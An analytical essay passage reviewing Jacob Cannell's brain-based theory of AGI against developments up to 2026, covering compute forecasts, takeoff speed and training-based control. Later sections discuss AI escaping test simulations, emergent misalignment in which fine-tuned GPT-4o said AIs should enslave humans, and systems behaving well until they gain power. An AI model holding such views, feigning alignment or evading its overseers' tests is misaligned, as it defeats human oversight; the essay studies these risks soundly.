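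Cannell thought his theory supported Hanson's side of the foom debate, though he later explained that he agreed with Hanson only on that question. He thought Hanson's views on AGI more generally leaned towards evolved modularity.

One commenter argued that the brain's architecture left much more room for improvement than Cannell allowed, because a truly universal learner would rewire itself to do arithmetic and would not have needed to invent the calculator. Cannell answered that neurons are about a million times slower than computer circuits, so a person who does a simple sum in under a second has taken perhaps a dozen steps, which is close to the best possible. The commenter replied that people can read a page of sums much faster than they can solve them, and asked why the brain can't solve them all at once. Cannell cited the brain's small working memory and the number of steps each sum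 needs. That explains the failure, but a better architecture could improve on a brain held back by a small working memory, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

### V_V's objections

V_V's main biological objection was that human brains all have much the same layout. If researchers train an artificial network twice from different random starting points, its units specialise differently each time. In people, by contrast, vision, hearing and speech are located in much the same parts of the brain, and work is divided consistently between the left and right halves. V_V thought this pointed to a genetic plan.

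Cannell replied that geography could explain most of it. The brain has to keep its wiring short, so each function has a best location, and the visual area develops where the visual signals arrive. V_V objected that the eyes are at the front of the head and the visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that the signals pass first through the thalamus, a relay near the centre, so moving the visual cortex forward would not help. This is a reasonable explanation for the position of the sensory areas, but it is less convincing for the difference between left and right, which his answer did not address.

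They also disagreed about how to compare learning speed fairly. V_V said people need far less practice than DeepMind's Atari program. Cannell thought the program had learned remarkably fast for one that started from nothing, since a human player already has years of practice at seeing and moving. He was right that an adult is a poor comparison for an untrained network. But a child who has learned one game can use much of that knowledge in the next, while DeepMind trained a new network for every game.

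The most technical dispute was about parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing any single digit reverses the answer. A learner that has seen all but one of the digits can still only guess the answer, so small improvements in its program don't make its answers more accurate. V_V said that no machine learning system had learned such a function efficiently, that an ordinary person could do so from a few examples, and that more computing power would not help.

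Cannell doubted that people would find parity so easy unless they already knew about odd and even numbers. V_V suggested that a Stone Age person could go along a row of black and white pebbles and flip a mental switch at each black one. Another reader then wrote a program to test the claim. A tiny network that read one digit at a time learned parity in a few minutes on a laptop, but many settings failed, and the reader admitted that the method did little better than trying simple programs at random.

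While they were arguing, DeepMind published a paper on a network that learned parity for strings of up to 250 digits, even though it received all the digits at once. V_V reported the result and wrote that it had increased their belief in the generality of neural networks. Cannell added that people cannot do this version of the task, since nobody can glance at a card with 60 digits and immediately give their parity. The result counted against V_V's claim that neural networks could not learn such functions. But DeepMind had used a more elaborate architecture, not just a larger network, so the result also supported the commenters who expected progress to come from new designs.

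### Values inside a black box

Cannell's plan to raise an AI well worried one commenter under *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. The commenter wanted to see what they were programming and refused to trust a supposedly benevolent AGI whose values came from training that nobody could inspect. Cannell said that brain-like AI need not be a black box. Neuroscientists were already learning to look inside real brains, he said, and a simulated brain would be much easier to examine. Its developers could search logs of its thoughts.

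Recording every signal in a network is easy, but understanding the signals is much harder. Another reader asked how anyone could tell from the logs whether an AI knew it was in a simulation, and Cannell does not seem to have answered. He did relax the requirement that the AI never suspect it was in one. He observed that the ancient gnostics believed the visible world was a kind of false creation but had no idea how to escape it. It would be enough if the AI took so long to escape that its developers could judge its character first.

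He was more worried about the utility function. Simple goals such as gaining knowledge or keeping one's options open are easier to build than concern for other people, and he thought an AI with only simple goals might turn out like a sociopath. His method offered a way to test an AI's values, but he knew of no realistic proposal for building altruism into an AGI based on machine learning.

### The argument over MIRI

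Loosemore said nobody had shown that maximizing a utility function produces intelligence, and he accused MIRI of treating the idea as beyond question. Another commenter disagreed, noting that MIRI's Nate Soares saw about a 15% chance that the standard theory of utility would prove inadequate.

A defender of MIRI then distinguished how people would build AGI from how they could make it safe. MIRI could accept that someone might well build AGI without any clean theory and still believe that the result would probably be disastrous. MIRI studied mathematics because it seemed the least useless tool for making a self-improving system safe, and this did not commit it to a prediction about how AGI would arrive.

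Cannell thought machine learning would reach AGI the way engineers achieved flight, through steady experiment with some help from biology. By 1900, he wrote, engineers had known the basic mathematics of lift and drag for almost a century, and combustion engines were ready, but they still lacked a way to control an aircraft. The Wright brothers watched birds turn by tilting their whole bodies, and copied them by twisting the wings of their aircraft. Cannell added that strict proofs of safety were probably impossible for anything as complex as the real world, and that an AGI only had to be as safe as a human.

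The analogy supports Cannell's view of how inventors work, but the defender had not disputed that. It is weaker as an argument about safety, because the Wrights could crash a glider, repair it and try again, while MIRI feared a system that might not give its builders a second chance. Cannell thought they would get one, since the first AGIs would be less capable than people. He also thought the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made a very rapid rise unlikely. In the essay, however, he had written that the trend "still has some steam left" for graphics chips, and gave this as a reason AGI might appear suddenly.

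## How does the deep learning forecast read in 2026?

Cannell was right that progress in AI would come from deep learning. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learned their abilities from data through general training methods. Nobody has built anything comparable by writing separate programs for language, vision and planning.

Whether this is AGI depends on the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too, but neither offered a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed. One of these, ARC-AGI-3, requires an agent to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard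 test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to half. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). That is faster than the doubling times Greenblatt (2025) gave in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which were around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

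Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration beginning around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may be weaker where correctness is hard to verify. If AGI has to cover most intellectual work, the best models are at or near that level in programming, but there is more doubt about other kinds of work.

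Cannell had also expected the builder to be a large organization. Google, which owned DeepMind, was the obvious candidate and is now one of the three leaders. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not exist when the essay appeared. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Both started small but needed billions of dollars from investors to train their models, so Cannell was right about the resources.

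Cannell's remark that AGI "may appear suddenly" now looks weaker. By 2023 he was describing progress as largely smooth, and Greenblatt noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

### Did matching the brain's computing power matter?

In 2015 Cannell compared the size of networks with the size of the brain. In an essay on AI timelines in October 2022 he switched to the total computation that a system uses while it learns:

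P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations per time step and T is the number of steps. For a human, he started from about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. He counted these as roughly 10¹⁶ operations on a graphics chip, because a brain does little work for inactive connections, while a chip usually computes them all. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁵ operations. He then ranked animals and AI systems on the same scale.

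| System | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari player | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thought this order matched most people's intuitions about which systems are more capable. He extended the trend in computing power to predict that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. That forecast has held up well. The following year he wrote in a comment that the greatest validation of his 2015 essay was that AI systems had begun to match human performance at similar levels of training compute.

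GPT-4's training compute matches Cannell's estimates for the brain, but only loosely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023), he put the brain's lifetime total at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, and a few days later he put the equivalent on graphics chips at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. His estimate for GPT-4, about 10²⁵, is at the top of the first range and in the middle of the second. Together the two ranges run from 10²³ to 10²⁶, so totals that differ by a factor of 1,000 could count as a match, which makes the match weak evidence for the theory.

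The brain and the GPT models also reach similar totals in very different ways. Cannell estimated that a person thinks at about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which makes 10 billion tokens over a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds. GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as many, and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as many. The networks were correspondingly smaller. GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses, so by the measure Cannell used in 2015 it was still hundreds of times too small.

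A comment on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) raises a more basic difficulty. Cannell drew on the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform the same tasks. Estimates of what a simulation requires do not establish that a brain and a network with equal computing totals have done equal amounts of useful work.

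Cannell believed that progress was limited more by hardware than by ideas, so researchers would find the right algorithms soon after they could afford the hardware to test them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher with an interest in neuroscience, was less sure in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He pointed to belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982, and asked why nobody had published it in 1962 or even 1922. He wouldn't have been surprised by a gap of 10 or 20 years between affordable hardware and AGI.

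Recent history partly supports both views. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured coincided with models that learn through reinforcement to reason at length before answering, and larger training runs alone did not cause it. But researchers found this method within about two years of GPT-4's release, much sooner than Byrnes's example suggests.

### How brain-like are today's models?

The learner Cannell described in 2015 had a body, senses and a reward system, and improved continuously through experience. A modern language model is usually a transformer, a network that processes many tokens in parallel. It first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and then developers train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Its main weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

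Cannell accepted many of these differences. He wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 still lacked much of a human expert's ability to handle new problems, and that transformers lack the brain's feedback loops. But he thought the resemblance was close in the ways that mattered. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he compared training on the internet to distillation, in which engineers train one network on the inputs and outputs of another until it behaves similarly. People's writing is a partial record of their thinking, so a model that learns to predict it becomes a partial copy of human minds. This would explain why language models write poems, respond to flattery and struggle to multiply large numbers.

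The argument is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who had expected AI minds to be alien, but it is weaker support for the 2015 theory of the brain. If models resemble people because they learned from people's writing, the resemblance doesn't show whether the learning algorithms are alike. Cannell also cited brain-imaging studies in which the internal states of language models predicted activity in people's language areas, in some tests as accurately as the noise in the scans allowed. But a model can make such predictions because it represents the same features of a sentence, even if it learned them in another way.

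Byrnes had proposed a compromise. He thinks Cannell's theory is an excellent starting point for the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, and evolved modularity is an equally good one for the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small inborn circuits produce hunger, fear and other drives. He guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. That is a lot of inborn detail for a theory in which nearly everything is learned, but very little compared with the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

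In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, Byrnes still holds that the cortex runs a different and more powerful learning algorithm than language models do. The best evidence for his view is the thousand lifetimes of text used to train them, since a person becomes competent with far less. Cannell would answer that a smaller network needs more data for the same total computation. Nobody can settle this by looking at finished models, because both men expect capable systems either way.

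Cannell believed that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about three times the size and three times the training period, and that this tenfold increase in learning was enough to produce language. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes instead that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four different architectures for sending feedback through the brain. In nine of ten mammal species he examined, the density of ion channels in the cortex follows one rule. Human neurons have fewer channels than that rule predicts, which he thinks frees energy for long-distance connections. The four architectures are still a proposal, and saving energy on ion channels might be the sort of small adjustment that makes scaling possible. But they are a reason to doubt that size and training time explain the whole difference between humans and other primates.

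### How fast will the rise be?

In 2015 Cannell thought a very rapid rise to superintelligence unlikely. He defended this view most fully in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (April 2023), where he defined foom as a rise from the ability of one human to that of a civilization within days or hours. An AI that redesigns itself has to train the new version, which takes computing power. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million top-end AI chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a combined total of at most about 10²¹.

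Suppose an AI seized every one of them, and each new level of intelligence took ten times the training of the last. The time for each level then depends on how much training a human-level system needs:

| Level reached | If human level takes 10²⁴ operations | If it takes 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One above human | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Two above | 28 hours | 4 months |
| Three above | 12 days | 3 years |

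Cannell thought the left-hand column was improbable, because it also requires efficient training across chips scattered around the world. He estimated that only about 10% of those chips were available to rent, and that renting them all would cost more than $1 million an hour. The calculation is useful, but its inputs go out of date quickly. Nvidia now sells millions of faster chips a year, so the same method gives shorter times today. The method also assumes that every improvement needs a full training run.

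His other defence was that the brain is already close to the physical limits of conventional computing, which would leave an AI little room to become vastly more efficient. This claim did badly under scrutiny. In 2023, readers held a contest for the best technical arguments about it, with $150 prizes partly funded by Cannell. One winner, spxtr, considered a 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal and loses 906 milliwatts as heat. In theory it could carry about 160 billion bits a second, using roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had put the theoretical minimum near 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. According to the *Award Ceremony* post, the organizer, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical.

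Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a machine could be bigger. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. MIRI's essay *The Problem* similarly argues that connecting ten times as many chips is easier than expanding the human birth canal, so AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. This seems to be a decisive argument against the idea that efficiency limits how far AI can go, but a weaker one against Cannell's point about speed, because factories take time to build.

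The most useful reply came from Mishka, a commenter on the second essay. Mishka imagined OpenAI or DeepMind creating an AI researcher as good as its own staff, then running many copies to help design better ones. The copies would mostly adjust and combine existing models, and would seldom need a large training run. Another reader expected this to bring a hundredfold improvement, give or take a factor of ten, over 6 to 12 months. Cannell said he could almost have written much of Mishka's account himself, but he thought large training runs would remain important.

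Something like the early part of that story may be happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

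An intelligence explosion requires AI research to keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips, so doubling its speed once would not be enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a shortage could start to matter later. He therefore updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

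Cannell's prediction that AI's rise would not take mere hours has held. But Yudkowsky's 2008 argument had allowed for a rise that took two years, so Cannell won his case partly by arguing against the most extreme version. Neither Cannell's chip arithmetic nor METR's evidence rules out a hundredfold improvement in a year, which would leave governments very little time to react.

### Does control over training control the outcome?

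Cannell wrote in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that control over training is "the most natural and straightforward way to control the outcome". AI companies have followed this advice in that they shape their models' behaviour mainly by choosing data and rewards. The results are often good but can surprise the people who chose the data.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the security hole. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the view that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the examples explained that the user wanted insecure code for a class. The researchers had controlled every example, and the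 training did determine the outcome, but they had not foreseen what the model would generalise from it.

Cannell also wrote in 2015 that the data is "all that matters". Byrnes gives a reason to reject this, arguing that one brain-like algorithm trained with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of goals. The systems might all behave alike for a while, because knowledge, money and allies are useful for almost any goal. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of what each system would do once it had power.

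In 2022 Cannell proposed rewarding an AI for maximising people's empowerment, roughly the number of options they will have in the future. This was meant to avoid having to list human values. Byrnes objected that people want power so they can use it for things such as friendship and beauty. An AI that always wanted them to have more options later would never want them to use that power, and might alter their desires to stop them. Cannell suggested that the AI could aim to empower people by a fixed date, such as 2048, and have no preference about what they did with the power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would remove that problem but still doubted that training would produce exactly the intended goal.

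Byrnes and Cannell had a similar argument about Cannell's plan to test AIs in simulated worlds without computers. Byrnes liked the tests as an extra layer of protection, but worried that an AI that behaves well in such a world might change when it learns about computers. Cannell answered that people born in the year 2000 are not much less aligned than people born in the year 0. The companies have instead trained their models on internet text, which covers computers, simulations and AI safety tests, before testing them, so the models lack the ignorance Cannell considered essential.

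A more radical objection is that today's models are the wrong thing to study. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that the danger comes from systems that can secretly plan towards their own goals, as humans can. He thought language models lacked this ability, so they were safe at any size but also limited in capability, and "not going to produce stellar scientific discoveries". He argued that removing this limit would also remove the guarantee of safety, perhaps without researchers noticing.

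The prediction about discoveries has failed, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have since solved famous open problems. So either models can make major discoveries without the kind of planning he feared, or they have acquired that planning and his assurance that they are safe no longer holds. One commenter had anticipated the first possibility, giving about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while still doing all its serious planning in readable text, which developers could monitor for plots.

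Ruthenis's caution about extrapolation has held up better than his forecast. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes likewise argued that reassurance drawn from language models would no longer hold if developers trained later systems substantially differently. The shift from predicting text to reinforcement learning has already weakened Cannell's distillation argument, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks can learn strategies that no human wrote down.

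MIRI's leaders now describe AI in terms close to Cannell's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, and that nobody understands the resulting billions of numbers. They conclude that nobody can reliably choose what such a system will want. MIRI has moved its main effort from the mathematics of its 2015 agenda to public communication and policy, and calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Cannell hoped to see AIs raised carefully in simulations, but in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he admitted that the world did not seem to be coordinating on that either.
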